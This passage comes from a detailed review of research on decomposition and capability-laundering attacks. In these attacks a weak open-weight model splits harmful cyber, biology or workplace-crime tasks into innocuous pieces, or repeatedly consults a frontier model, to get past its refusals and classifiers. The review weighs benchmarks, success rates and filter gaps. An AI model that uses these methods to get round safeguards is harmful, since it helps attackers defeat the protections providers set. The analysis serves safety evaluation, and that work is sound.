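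The zeros for Claude 3 also depend on how hard the team tried to get past its refusals. The direct requests included only mild jailbreak attempts, and the team concedes that stronger jailbreaks might have done better than combinations on some tasks. They consider this largely irrelevant, because combining models still helps an adversary of limited ability and would still work against a model that nobody could jailbreak. That is a good reply to the question of whether refusals can ever be enough, but it doesn't settle how much combining models added to an attacker's options in 2024, since someone with a working jailbreak for Opus had little need of Llama 2. That may have changed since. In later tests by Brown and colleagues, the best jailbreaks matched or beat decomposition on several older models but fell far behind it on GPT-5.

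### Whether misuse grows as the models improve

Jones and colleagues conclude that misuse of combinations will get worse as either model improves, but the evidence about the strong model is weaker than this suggests. Pairing Llama 2 70B with Haiku raised the success rate on planted flaws from 3% to 39%, and replacing Haiku with Opus added less than 4 points. The planted-flaw and hacking experiments included seven cases in which a weak model was tested with all three Claude models. Opus gave the highest success rate in five of them, but the rate rose at each step from Haiku to Sonnet to Opus in only two, and many of the differences were within the margin of error.

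A likely explanation is that the exercises were hard for Llama 2 but easy enough for Haiku, which left Opus little room to do better. Harder tasks should separate the strong models more clearly. Kaunismaa and colleagues found a larger gain from more capable strong models, but they used a different setup, training the weak model on the strong model's answers.

Refusals complicate the comparison between the weak models. Llama 2 13B did worse than the smaller 7B model, apparently because it refused more often. When given Opus's program, the 13B model refused 84% of the time, against 45% for the 7B model and 2% for the 70B model. Excluding refusals, the success rates with Opus are about 18% for the 7B model, 25% for the 13B model and 43% for the 70B model, though the 13B figure is based on only about 49 programs, which may have been the easier cases. An attacker can cheaply remove a downloaded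 model's refusals, so these adjusted rates are probably more relevant, and they support the paper's claim.

The best weak model also depends on the task. With Opus, Mixtral did better than Mistral 7B on the hacking scripts (22% against 5%) but worse on the planted flaws (31% against 50%). Writing a script from loosely related examples and editing a finished program seem to require different abilities.

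As the weak model becomes more capable, the uplift from the strong model can shrink even while the success rate rises, as in the toy calculation. Llama 2 70B gained about 40 points from Opus, while Mixtral, which was far better at planting flaws on its own, gained 6. Total misuse could therefore grow while each strong model is responsible for a smaller share of it.

The authors describe their results as a lower bound, since an attacker could let the weak model query the strong one repeatedly or train the weak model to make better use of the strong one's help. Russinovich and colleagues have since tested repeated querying.

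### What "perfectly aligned" means

One of the paper's main claims is that "even a perfectly aligned frontier model can enable harms" without producing a malicious output. A frontier model is one of the most capable of its time. "Aligned" here means that the model reliably refuses to produce anything malicious and nobody has circumvented its safeguards. This is narrower than a common meaning in AI safety, that a model's goals match what people want.

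The planted-flaw experiment is close to a direct test of the claim in this narrower sense. Opus refused all 300 direct requests, so on this task it behaved as a perfectly aligned model would. When Opus instead wrote programs without the flaw and Llama 2 70B edited them, the pair succeeded in 43% of cases. The hacking experiment is a less direct test because the weak model chose the related tasks, and the claim holds only if those tasks were harmless.

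A model aligned in the broader sense would face much the same difficulty, because a request for a sound program looks the same whoever sends it. A model that remembered related requests, or asked why a user wanted something unusual, might do somewhat better, but the experiments didn't test either approach.

The word "enable" is also weaker than it may sound. Jones and colleagues point out that a model good only at explaining things could enable misuse by making complicated material easier for a weak model to handle. The same explanations could help people repair software, and they want developers to weigh such benefits against the risks. Their argument doesn't imply that developers should withhold every model that could contribute to a harmful result.

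The results imply that perfect refusal is a poor definition of safety. The paper rejects it as both too strict and too lax. That definition would make a simple spell-checker unsafe, because a spell-checker corrects harmful text without objection, and it would count a new model as safe even if the model gave users of existing open-weight models dangerous new abilities. The paper instead treats safety as a property of all the available models together.

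This also creates more places to intervene. The paper suggests that websites could use strong models to screen what people upload, such as code on a software-sharing site. This screening could catch a planted flaw regardless of which model added it, but not a hacking script that the attacker runs privately.

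## Benchmarks that measure how much the refusing model adds

A fair test of how much a strong model adds needs tasks that the weak model fails at and the strong model refuses. The example tasks from the 2024 experiments no longer meet both requirements, and neither do the best-known public test sets.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) checked two of these sets in *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*, the full version of their workshop paper. HarmBench is a collection of openly harmful requests. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, could do more than 90% of the HarmBench tasks with minimal prompting, which leaves a strong model almost nothing to add. WMDP is the multiple-choice set from the leakage experiments. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the WMDP questions without refusing, so an attacker could ask them directly.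 The team also looked for suitable tasks among hard mathematics problems and standard jailbreak requests, and found none.

### Uplift as a difference

Brown and colleagues measure uplift by subtraction:

uplift = success rate of the attack − success rate of the weak model alone

If the weak model succeeds 25% of the time alone and 45% of the time with the strong model's help, the uplift is 20 percentage points. Uplift depends on what the attacker already has, so a strong model has no single uplift score.

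An attacker can gain from a developer's service even if they already have the model it runs. The team gives the example of someone whose computer runs the model a hundred times more slowly than the service, which could therefore help them a great deal on long tasks. The team also suggests that a compliant weak model can serve as a cheap, imperfect substitute for a person without expertise. If so, the benchmark roughly indicates how much a strong model would help such a person, though only experiments with people could confirm this.

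### From 4,800 candidates to 50 questions

Since no existing set would do, the team generated its own. GPT-4.1 rewrote WMDP's biology questions to make them harder and more plainly harmful, which produced 4,800 candidates. The candidates then had to pass three filters:

| Filter | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Several strong models that don't refuse all give the same answer | 4,042 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet refuses the question | 1,227 |
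| Two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mixtral 8x22B, get it wrong in at least four of five attempts | 50 |

(An appendix counts 7,500 candidates over three rounds, which would make the yield even lower.)

The last filter removed 96% of the questions that reached it. If the open-weight models had picked answers at random from four options, about 63% of the questions would have survived, so the models must have contained relevant knowledge for most of them. Most of what Claude refused here was therefore within reach of models that anyone could download, although these were only multiple-choice questions.

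The final 50 questions seem to be hard. The team compared the scores of ten models that rarely refuse with a measure of general ability in biology. The rank correlation was 0.94 for the new questions and only 0.11 for WMDP, so models that were better at biology reliably did better on the new set.

### What fifty multiple-choice questions can show

With 50 questions, each one is worth 2 percentage points. If the questions are a sample from a larger collection, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points. The team ran most attacks five times, which averages out the models' randomness but doesn't make the sample of questions larger. Comparisons between attacks are somewhat more precise because every attack uses the same questions, but a gap of 5 points is still very weak evidence that one attack is better than another.

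Guessing gives a score of 25%. Someone who knew the answers to 27% of the questions and guessed the rest would score 45%. Models that refuse can score far below 25%, because a refusal counts as a wrong answer.

The answer key is also less reliable than an ordinary exam's. Nobody established the correct answers independently, so an answer counts as correct if several strong models agreed on it. Models trained on similar material can make the same mistake. The difficulty filter could concentrate such mistakes, because a weak model that answers correctly will be marked wrong, and the question will stay in the set. The high correlation with biological ability makes it unlikely that the key is mostly wrong, but the better models could still share some errors.

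Qwen2.5-7B was one of the two models in the difficulty filter and later served as the weak model in the main attacks, so the benchmark consists of questions chosen partly because this model fails them. That guarantees a low baseline, but another weak model with different knowledge gaps might need less help.

### GPT-5 and the models that jailbreaks still beat

Each attack could query the strong model up to twelve times per question. For GPT-5, the results were:

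| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Asking GPT-5 directly | 1.3% |
| Best jailbreak | 18.7% |
| Decomposition | 45.3% |
| Decomposition with a better-trained decomposer | 50.6% |

The better-trained decomposer was Qwen2.5-7B, further trained on examples of how to split up harmless exam questions. This training didn't make the model more knowledgeable, since Qwen scored about the same with the trained decomposer as without it when answering its own subquestions.

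Qwen2.5-7B alone does no better than guessing. Compared with that baseline, GPT-5 added about 20 points with the ordinary decomposer and 25 with the trained one. A stricter baseline has Qwen split each question and answer the parts itself, as in the splitting control that Jones and colleagues used. Qwen then scored between 28% and 33%, depending on the number of parts, which reduces GPT-5's contribution to between 12 and 21 points.

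The gap between decomposition and the best jailbreak is probably smaller than it looks in the table. In decomposition, the weak model always picks an option, so it gets some questions right by luck, whereas a refused jailbreak scores nothing. A real attacker whose jailbreak failed could also guess. If all the failures were refusals, guessing on those questions would raise the jailbreak's score from 18.7% to about 39%. Decomposition's advantage over jailbreaks is therefore between 6 and 27 points, and a 6-point difference could be due to chance.

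On Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, jailbreaks matched or beat decomposition. Results were also mixed in the paper's first version, which tested six older models. The best jailbreak beat the best decomposition on o1-preview by 76% to 64%, and the two were almost level on Claude 3.7 Sonnet (67% and 66%). On OpenAI's o3, which refused more than 90% of the questions when asked directly, decomposition beat jailbreaks by 69% to 57%. Decomposition seems most useful to an attacker when the strong model is good at refusing. A developer who improves a model's resistance to jailbreaks should therefore expect determined attackers to switch methods.

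GPT-5 answered 48% of the subtasks but only 1% of the whole questions, which explains much of its result. It still withheld an answer to about half of the subtasks, so the decomposer often failed to make them look harmless. The attack could work despite these gaps because a few relevant facts may be enough to eliminate the wrong options. Missing answers would be a bigger problem in a task with several indispensable steps.

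### Whether the strong model deserves the credit

Splitting a question also gives the models more text and computing time, which alone can improve answers. The team tested this explanation on WMDP's biology questions, which strong models answer without refusing. Splitting lowered the score compared with asking the strong model directly. Some information is evidently lost when a weak model chooses the subquestions and combines the answers, so the attack makes sense only when the strong model would refuse the original question.

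A related test used GPT-4.1 as the strong model and Mixtral 8x22B as the weak one. On the 50 refused questions, the pair's score rose steadily as the number of subquestions increased. When Mixtral answered its own subquestions, adding more did not change the score. In Glukhov and colleagues' first experiment, by contrast, a small Mistral model gained almost as much from a copy of itself as from a larger model. The difficulty filter probably explains the difference, since it kept only questions that the weak models couldn't already answer.

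### Uplift to larger open-weight models

Brown and colleagues repeated the biology test with four open-weight models that were much closer to the frontier. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with uncertainties of about 2 to 6 points.

| Weak model | Alone | With GPT-5 | With Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68 | 78 | 88 |
| Qwen3-235B | 73 | 73 | 85 |
| Kimi K2 | about 50 | 76 | 83 |
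| Llama 3.1 405B | 34 | 71 | 81 |

The largest gains, for Llama and Kimi, are misleading because both models refused many of the questions, which lowered their scores when they worked alone. An attacker could remove those refusals instead of consulting another model. The two Qwen models give a better idea of the uplift. GPT-5 added 10 points to the older model's score and nothing to the newer one's, while Gemini added 20 points to the older model's score and 12 to the newer one's.

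Qwen2.5-72B scored 68% by itself, while the smaller Qwen2.5-7B scored 51% with GPT-5's help and the better decomposer. So in 2025, an attacker with these questions would have done better to download a larger model than to consult GPT-5 through a small one. The team spent less time tuning the attack for the larger models, so they may have missed some uplift. But the best open-weight models have improved a great deal since, and the benchmark would now need harder questions to detect any uplift that remains.

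The team also generated 15 cybersecurity questions, on which the uplift was smaller. They attribute this partly to the strong models refusing far fewer of these questions, which gives an attacker less reason to split the task. Each question counts for almost 7 points, so the result is weak evidence about cybersecurity in general.

### Whether stronger answering models help more

Brown and colleagues mainly compared attacks on several strong models. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* kept the attack and the weak model fixed and varied only the model that answers the subquestions, to test whether the risk grows as models improve.

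The paper has a theoretical reason to expect that it might. Imagine an ideal model that reproduces the patterns of its training data perfectly, and suppose that its answers to k permitted questions have some chance R* of combining into a harmful result. A real model has a corresponding chance R, and the two can't differ by more than

|R − R*| ≤ √(kΔ / 2)

where Δ is the real model's average excess loss, meaning how much worse than the ideal model it predicts an answer. Larger models usually have a smaller Δ, which tightens the limit on how far their risk can be from R*, though the actual gap need not shrink. If the training data contain the scattered ingredients of a harmful result, R* may be high.

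The bound is too loose to predict much. With five questions, it stops restricting anything once Δ reaches 0.4 nats for a whole answer, and a real model can easily exceed that over a few sentences. It also limits the difference in both directions, so the theorem allows a larger model to be less risky than a smaller one.

A small experiment tested the mechanism with 100 harmless how-to articles. The researchers broke the instructions into separate facts, then trained tiny language models on ordinary web text that included the facts but not the instructions. The wider models, which had more parameters, assigned higher probability to the missing instructions. Their advantage over a control based on a different 100 articles also grew with width. This supports the idea that larger models are better at recovering a whole from its parts, although these models were far smaller than any that people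 use.

The main experiment covered 600 harmful goals in 12 fields, from exam cheating to bioterrorism. A version of Qwen2.5-14B without refusals turned each goal into five neutrally worded questions. Eight models answered the same 3,000 questions, and the 14B model then combined each model's answers into a plan for the original goal. Four language models judged the plans two at a time, without knowing which models had supplied the answers, and chose the one that would help more in practice. A comparison counted only if at least three judges agreed.

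Within both families of open-weight models in the test, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3, the larger models tended to produce more helpful plans than the smallest one. A separate rating of each plan from 0 to 1 gave the same broad pattern:

| Answering model | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.85 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.94 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.96 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.91 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.95 |
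| Gemma 3 27B | 0.95 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.95 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.98 |

Qwen3 0.6B is a tiny model with little technical knowledge, yet plans based on its answers received 85% of the maximum rating. Either the judges were very lenient or the much larger 14B model supplied a lot of the content itself. The 14B model was told to use only the answers it received, but the researchers didn't test it without those answers. The experiment can therefore rank the answering models, but it can't show how much any of them added, so it doesn't measure uplift as Brown and colleagues define it.

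Even the ranking of the top models is uncertain, since all four judges chose the same winner between GPT-5.2 and Qwen3 32B for only 123 of the 600 goals. The paper acknowledges that some judges agreed poorly and that human experts would have to review the plans before the scores could support claims about real harm.

Across the eight models, about 90% of the answers contained no refusal. DeepSeek-Chat refused most firmly, giving no useful information in 11% of its answers, and it did worse in the comparisons than the larger Qwen and Gemma models. GPT-5.2 refused completely in only 2% of its answers but partially in 19%, withholding some of the answer while still giving relevant information. Its plans nevertheless received the highest average rating. OpenAI's safe-completion training encourages such partial answers, which are sensible when a reply is used on its own but may give a decomposer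 much of what it needs.

Refusal training probably worked as intended in some of these refusals. The researchers asked the 14B model to make the questions neutral but didn't report checking that it had, and one question printed in the paper still openly mentions a deception. The 90% figure therefore includes both questions that looked harmless and others that a careful model should have refused.

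### Agents that carry out a task in pieces

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested whether agents would carry out harmful work given to them in pieces. Their benchmark, DecompBench, has 253 tasks in a simulated workplace with databases, code repositories, a chat service and shared files. Nearly half of the tasks involve financial crime or falsifying audit records, and the rest include data theft and harassment.

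The team wrote 101 templates by hand, each a chain of steps in which no single step achieves the goal, and used software to turn them into specific tasks. GPT-4o then split each task into three to nine subtasks, averaging six. The agent received one subtask at a time and had no memory of earlier conversations, but its changes to the simulated workplace remained. An attempt succeeded only if it passed every check on the final result. About three-quarters of the checks followed fixed rules, such as looking for a particular database entry, and GPT-4o judged the rest at least in part.

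To check whether the subtasks looked harmless on their own, the researchers gave each of the 1,522 subtasks, without the rest of its task, to three *guard models*, small models trained to flag unsafe text. The guard models labelled between 96.5% and 97.3% of the subtasks harmless. A human annotator checked 150 of the subtasks and agreed with the guard models' labels 95% to 99% of the time. But a task has six subtasks on average, so if the flagged subtasks were spread at random, about one task in six would contain at least one.

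A subtask in DecompBench can also look harmless without being harmless. The same agent does every step, so at some point it may falsify a record or send out private data, even if the instruction makes this look like routine maintenance. A perfectly informed model should refuse those steps. In the planted-flaw experiment, by contrast, Claude wrote a sound program and another model did the damage. DecompBench therefore tests how reliably an agent refuses when it doesn't know the purpose of its work, rather than how much a strong model adds through harmless help.

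The table gives the percentage of tasks that each agent refused and the percentage that it fully completed. For split tasks, refusing any subtask counted as refusing the whole task.

| Agent | Whole task: refused | Whole task: completed | Split task: refused | Split task: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94 | 0 | 17 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96 | 0 | 15 | 43 |
| GPT-5 | 93 | 0 | 9 | 64 |
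| GPT-5-mini | 88 | 0 | 6 | 68 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90 | 0 | 6 | 68 |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | 90 | 3 | 6 | 53 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B (open-weight) | 24 | 16 | 2 | 32 |

Splitting tasks almost eliminated refusals, even for models released in 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 complied with at least 83% of the split tasks. They refused more often than the older and smaller models, which may be because they are better at recognizing suspicious pieces.

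These two models also completed fewer tasks than their smaller relatives. Refusals account for only part of the difference. Claude Opus 5 completed 50% of the tasks it didn't refuse, against 73% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Kothamasu and colleagues read the records of the attempts and blamed overthinking. A model may also have sometimes become suspicious and held back without openly refusing, which the benchmark would count as a lack of ability. The team ran the larger models only once, though a gap this large is unlikely to be chance.

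To check that the tasks were hard enough, the researchers gave the whole tasks to Llama 3.1 8B with its refusals removed. It completed none of them, though it didn't refuse any. But they didn't report giving it the subtasks, and splitting can make a task not only less suspicious but also easier, because GPT-4o has already done much of the planning. Qwen3-Coder-30B's results show the size of this effect. Among the tasks it didn't refuse, it completed 21% of the whole ones and 33% of the split ones.

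An 8B model is also a very weak baseline for what an attacker could use in 2026. The open-weight GLM-5.3 completed 53% of the split tasks, slightly more than GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. An attacker who can run GLM-5.3 has no reason, based on these results, to use either closed model for these tasks.

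## Experiments in which a weak model repeatedly consults a strong one

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers decided how to divide the work before the strong model answered its first question. But someone working through a long task rarely knows in advance where they will get stuck. In September 2026, Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft published a test in which the weak model could return to the strong one whenever it needed help. They call this arrangement *capability laundering*.

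### The orchestrator and the consultant

The weak model, or *orchestrator*, runs on the attacker's own computer. It has the whole task and the working environment, such as the files and programs in a cybersecurity task. It chooses an action, reads the result and chooses again. When it lacks a fact or can't write a piece of code, it can query the strong model, the *consultant*. It then checks the answer, uses what it can and continues on its own.

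The consultant answers each question without access to the task, the earlier questions or its own earlier answers. It can test a calculation or a program in a private workspace, but it can't interact with the orchestrator's environment. It can also refuse to answer.

Software developers use a similar arrangement to save money. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) introduced a feature that lets a small Claude model carry out a job and consult the larger Opus on difficult decisions. On a web research benchmark, the small Haiku model scored 41.2% with Opus's advice and 19.7% alone. A stream of technical questions from a small model to a large one can therefore be ordinary traffic. The main difference is that Anthropic's adviser sees the context of the job, whereas an attacker's consultant sees only what the orchestrator reveals.

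### Why the design needs four conditions

The cybersecurity tests used two public benchmarks, neither of which uses a language model to judge success. CyBench consists of puzzles from hacking competitions in which the solver has to recover a hidden piece of text exactly. BountyBench uses real software projects with previously reported flaws. The model receives the report and has to exploit the flaw, and an attempt counts only if the exploit works on the flawed version and fails on the repaired one. Each benchmark supplied 43 usable tasks. A model had up to three attempts at each task and passed if any of them succeeded.

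| Condition | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| Strong model, given the whole task | Whether the strong model is able to do it |
| Strong model, given the whole task and an added policy against offensive hacking | Whether the strong model refuses under that policy |
| Orchestrator with its tools | Whether the weak model can already do it |
| Orchestrator with the same tools and a consultant | Whether consultation makes the difference |

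Without the first condition, a failure with consultation would be hard to interpret, because the consultant might have been unable to help. The second excludes tasks that an attacker could give the consultant whole. The third is necessary because the software that lets a model work over many steps can itself make the model much more capable. The third and fourth conditions both use this software, so its benefits should not be mistaken for the consultant's. Every question to the consultant also came with the added policy, so the consultant worked under the same rules that had made it refuse the whole task.

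A task is a *candidate* if the strong model solves it in the first condition, explicitly refuses it in the second, and the orchestrator fails all its attempts in the third. The researchers read the records to confirm the refusals, because a model can also fail a task without refusing it. They then measured:

recovery rate = candidates solved with consultation / all candidates

Each pair of models has its own set of candidates. GPT-5.5 solved 32 of the 43 CyBench tasks. Google's Gemma-4-31B could solve 18 of those with its tools alone, which left 14 candidates. The smaller Gemma-4-12B could solve only 11, which left 21. A recovery rate of 50% therefore means that consultation closed half of the gap between the two models in a pair. It does not directly measure the share of the whole benchmark that the pair can solve.

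### What the orchestrators recovered

The team tested four open-weight orchestrators, all with their refusals removed. The number in each name gives the model's size in billions of parameters.

| Orchestrator | CyBench with GPT-5.5 | CyBench with Claude Opus 4.8 | BountyBench with GPT-5.5 | BountyBench with Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 8 of 14 | 7 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 2 of 3 |
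| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 of 16 | 4 of 11 | 0 of 9 | 1 of 4 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 6 of 21 | 6 of 15 | 0 of 22 | 0 of 13 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 2 of 21 | 4 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 1 of 8 |

The choice of orchestrator mattered much more than the choice of consultant. Gemma-4-31B has the highest rate in every column. Its CyBench rates, 57% with GPT-5.5 and 78% with Opus, are not directly comparable because the two sets of candidate tasks differ. On the eight tasks in both sets, Gemma solved five with GPT-5.5 and seven with Opus. Muse-Glimmer recovered the same six tasks with either consultant.

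Recovery rates have different denominators, so the next table gives task counts for the 32 CyBench tasks that GPT-5.5 could solve. The last column includes tasks that the orchestrator had already solved alone.

| Orchestrator | Solved alone | Solved with GPT-5.5 available |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 18 | 26 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 | 22 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 11 | 17 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 11 | 13 |

By this count, Gemma-4-31B gained eight tasks while Qwen and Muse-Glimmer gained six each, so the three are closer than their recovery rates suggest. But Gemma's eight were probably harder, since it had already solved many of the easier tasks.

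All 14 of Gemma-4-31B's candidate tasks with GPT-5.5 were also candidates for Gemma-4-12B, which recovered none of them. Every task that the 12B model did recover, on either benchmark and with either consultant, was one the 31B model could do alone. An attacker with the 12B model would have gained more by downloading the 31B model than by consulting GPT-5.5. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues got a similar result with biology questions in 2025. But an attacker who already had the 31B model could still gain a good deal from a consultant, at least on CyBench.

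Few of the gains were on very difficult tasks. Muse-Glimmer recovered one puzzle that CyBench rates as hard, and no other orchestrator recovered any. Five of Gemma-4-31B's eight successes with GPT-5.5 were on puzzles with no difficulty rating, so it isn't clear how difficult they were.

### Skill in directing the work

Gemma-4-31B and Muse-Glimmer-30B are almost the same size and had the same tools and consultants. Russinovich and colleagues compared their records on one BountyBench task that was a candidate for both. Gemma succeeded on its recorded attempt with each consultant, asking three questions each time. It read the relevant files itself and asked about obstacles as it reached them, testing each answer before asking about the next.

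Muse-Glimmer failed all six of its attempts despite sending many questions. In the three attempts with Opus, it sent 18, 21 and 27. It repeatedly asked the consultant to read files that only Muse-Glimmer could open, and it kept sending questions about facts it had already received. Opus explicitly refused to answer 19 of the 66 questions. The consultant was equally knowledgeable in both cases, but Muse-Glimmer failed to identify which part of the job to hand over or when to stop.

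One task can illustrate this kind of failure but can't show how common it is. Working alone, Muse-Glimmer solved only one of the 23 BountyBench tasks that GPT-5.5 could solve, so it may have lacked the ability to do long tasks in general rather than skill at consulting. It used its consultants reasonably well on the shorter CyBench puzzles.

Qwen3.6-27B is a better match for Gemma-4-31B because each solved 14 of the 43 BountyBench tasks alone. With GPT-5.5's help, Gemma recovered three of its nine candidates and Qwen recovered none. That fits the idea that using a consultant takes a skill that solo scores don't measure. But the difference is only three tasks, and if the two models were equally good at using help, Gemma would still get all three successes about one time in ten.

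Better evidence comes from harmless programming tasks. In *Ask Your Advisor*, Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026) had a small Gemini model fix bugs in real software. The small model succeeded 18% of the time alone, and a larger Gemini model that did the whole job succeeded 62% of the time. The researchers then gave the small model similar amounts of advice from the large one, between two and three consultations per task, but varied the timing. Advice at random moments raised the small model's success rate to 28%. When a separately trained controller chose the moments, the rate reached 48%.

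When the small model's system decided for itself when to ask for advice, it asked less than once in every two tasks, usually late, and succeeded 29% of the time. When the controller chose the timing, 58% of the remaining failures occurred mainly because the small model ignored relevant advice. Timing mattered less on a more varied set of command-line tasks, where the success rate was 31% with random timing and 35% with the controller.

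An attacker's orchestrator has a harder job because it has to diagnose problems itself. The Gemini adviser saw the task and the work so far, so it could notice a problem that the small model had missed, but a consultant that sees only a separate question can't. However, the controller improved the results without any change to either Gemini model, so an orchestrator with a poor recovery rate in one setup might achieve a higher rate in a better one.

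The weak model may also need less skill when its helpers are more capable. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) found that the open-weight gpt-oss-120b solved none of a hard subset of CyBench on its own, but 37% to 40% of it when supervising GPT-5.2 agents.

### How much of the recovery is due to the consultant

The candidate rule makes consultation look better than it is. A task becomes a candidate after the orchestrator fails it three times, and the orchestrator then gets three more attempts with the consultant available. Some candidates will be tasks that the orchestrator can sometimes do alone but happened to fail. If it solves a task on one attempt in five, it has a 51% chance of failing three times in a row, which makes the task a candidate. It then has a 49% chance of succeeding at least once in the next three attempts,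 even if the consultant contributes nothing.

One could correct for luck by giving the orchestrator three more attempts at the candidates without a consultant and subtracting whatever it solved. Russinovich and colleagues tested the candidates with a consultant but reported no such repeat without one. Luck is unlikely to explain all the results. Muse-Glimmer had 35 chances on BountyBench to benefit from it, counting both consultants, and recovered nothing. On the task described above, Gemma also adopted the consultant's suggestions and got further as a result. But a few of the 31B model's successes could well have come from the extra attempts alone, which would affect the results considerably because there were 14 candidates or fewer.

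A consultant also adds working time. It could take up to 16 steps in its private workspace on each question, while the orchestrator had 15 rounds for an entire attempt at a CyBench puzzle. Some of the benefit might therefore come from the extra effort and a fresh start on a subproblem, regardless of which model was consulted. Glukhov and colleagues' first experiment included a control in which the orchestrator consulted a copy of itself, but the Microsoft team ran no such control. Their recovery rates therefore compare having a strong consultant with having none, and the advantage of a strong consultant over a weak one could be smaller.

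Even without these problems, the numbers would be imprecise. If the 14 candidates were a random sample of similar puzzles, 8 successes would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 33% to 79%. For 2 successes out of 3, the range is about 21% to 94%. The results are good evidence that consultation can help a capable orchestrator on some tasks, but they are not enough to predict how often it will.

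### Refusals that the researchers added

The most important limitation of the cybersecurity tests is that only the researchers' added policy made the models refuse the tasks. In the first condition, with the providers' own safeguards still on, GPT-5.5 solved 32 CyBench and 23 BountyBench tasks, and Opus 4.8 solved 25 and 14. Every candidate task was by definition one the strong model had already completed when asked directly, so an attacker with the same access would have had no reason to use an orchestrator.

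The tasks from 2024 have a similar weakness, but the Microsoft team knew about it and supplied the refusals deliberately. They tested what would happen if a provider adopted a stricter policy, and found that a model that refuses the whole task under that policy will still help with many of the pieces.

The researchers describe the test as conservative because the consultant received the policy with every question, on top of its normal safeguards. That's fair, but the policy explicitly allowed ordinary programming help. It also told the model to judge its assistance cumulatively over the conversation, and the consultant started afresh with each question, so it had no earlier exchanges to consider. The consultant was therefore following its rules when it helped with routine programming, much as Claude 3 Opus had been in the planted-flaw experiment.

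The cybersecurity tests are weak evidence about the filters that providers actually use. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 with safeguards that its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) described as the company's strongest so far. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 describes classifiers that by default block exploit development but allow vulnerability detection, which often has a legitimate purpose. On CyberGym, a benchmark in which models reproduce known flaws in real software, these safeguards cut the model's success rate from 78.8% to 1.0%.

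It is a little surprising, then, that Opus 4.8 completed 14 BountyBench tasks, all of which require a working exploit, with Anthropic's safeguards supposedly in place. The classifiers may react differently to the two benchmarks. The researchers' access may also have differed from an ordinary customer's, since Anthropic exempts some security professionals from its blocks and OpenAI loosens GPT-5.5's classifiers for vetted defenders.

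The candidate rule leaves out the tasks that matter most for judging those filters. If a provider's safeguards stopped the strong model from completing a task in the first condition, the task could not become a candidate, so the cybersecurity tests can't show whether an orchestrator would have completed it. The rule may also leave out tasks that the strong models could do under better conditions. Anthropic had dropped CyBench from its own testing because earlier results indicated that the benchmark was largely saturated, yet Opus solved only 25 of the 43 puzzles in these tests.

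### Consultation on biology requests

The biology tests come closer to testing real safeguards. GPT-5.5's filters consistently blocked the direct requests, whether or not the researchers added a policy. Because of this blocking, the team couldn't find out what GPT-5.5 would have achieved without its safeguards, so the tests have no candidate tasks or recovery rates and instead compare the quality of written answers.

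Gemma-4-31B was the only orchestrator. The requests covered five broad stages of a hypothetical biological attack: ideation, acquisition, modification, release and evasion. An expert in such risks wrote rubrics for judging how useful an answer would be to an attacker, and Grok-4.3 used them to score each answer from 0 to 100. Each average below covers 200 answers to 40 requests.

| Condition | Average score |
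|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, asked directly | 0.0 |
| Grok-4.3, asked directly | 26.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B, asked directly | 62.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B with tools | 75.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B with tools and GPT-5.5 | 83.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B with tools and Grok-4.3 | 83.1 |

GPT-5.5 and Grok scored low because requests were blocked or refused, so their scores don't measure their knowledge. Gemma, with its refusals removed, scored 62.3 without help.

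The best result is 20.8 points higher than Gemma's score alone. The tools account for 13.0 of those points and consultation for 7.8, a little over a third. An evaluation that compared Gemma alone only with the full arrangement would have overstated the consultant's contribution by a factor of almost three.

Even the 13 points may overstate how much the tools help a real attacker. Both conditions with tools gave Gemma information from the rubric, which the direct requests did not include. Some of the improvement could come from knowing what the judge was looking for, and an attacker doesn't have an expert's marking scheme. The comparison behind the 7.8 points is fairer because Gemma had this information in both conditions, but it also lacks a condition in which Gemma consults a copy of itself.

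Grok-4.3 acted as both a consultant and the judge, and a model may favor answers that contain its own ideas. The identical averages for the two consultants are some evidence against strong favoritism, which should have given Grok the higher average, but GPT-5.5 might have given better advice that the judge undervalued. The researchers add that a higher-scoring text may not be more useful in practice, and automated judges can overlook serious mistakes in technical instructions.

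Consultation helped most in the earlier stages, which overlap heavily with legitimate research. It added nothing measurable in the release stage and little in the evasion stage, where a question is more likely to reveal its purpose. Gains tended to be smallest in the stages where OpenAI's classifiers blocked many of the orchestrator's questions. This suggests that filters still work on pieces of a task that can't easily pass for ordinary science.

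The filters may not fully explain the small gains in these two stages. The gains were also small when Grok was the consultant, and Grok doesn't have a comparably strict filter on incoming biology requests. It scored zero on direct requests from both stages, so its own refusals may have had a similar effect. Or neither consultant may have had much to add to what Gemma could already write. To distinguish between these explanations, we would need to know what the consultants could contribute with their safeguards off.

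The setup also favored the attacker when questions were blocked. Each run had to include at least ten successful consultations, so a block delayed the orchestrator without ending the attempt. A provider that noticed one customer repeatedly triggering its biology filters could suspend the account, leaving the remaining questions unanswered.

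## Experiments that train a weak model on a strong model's harmless answers

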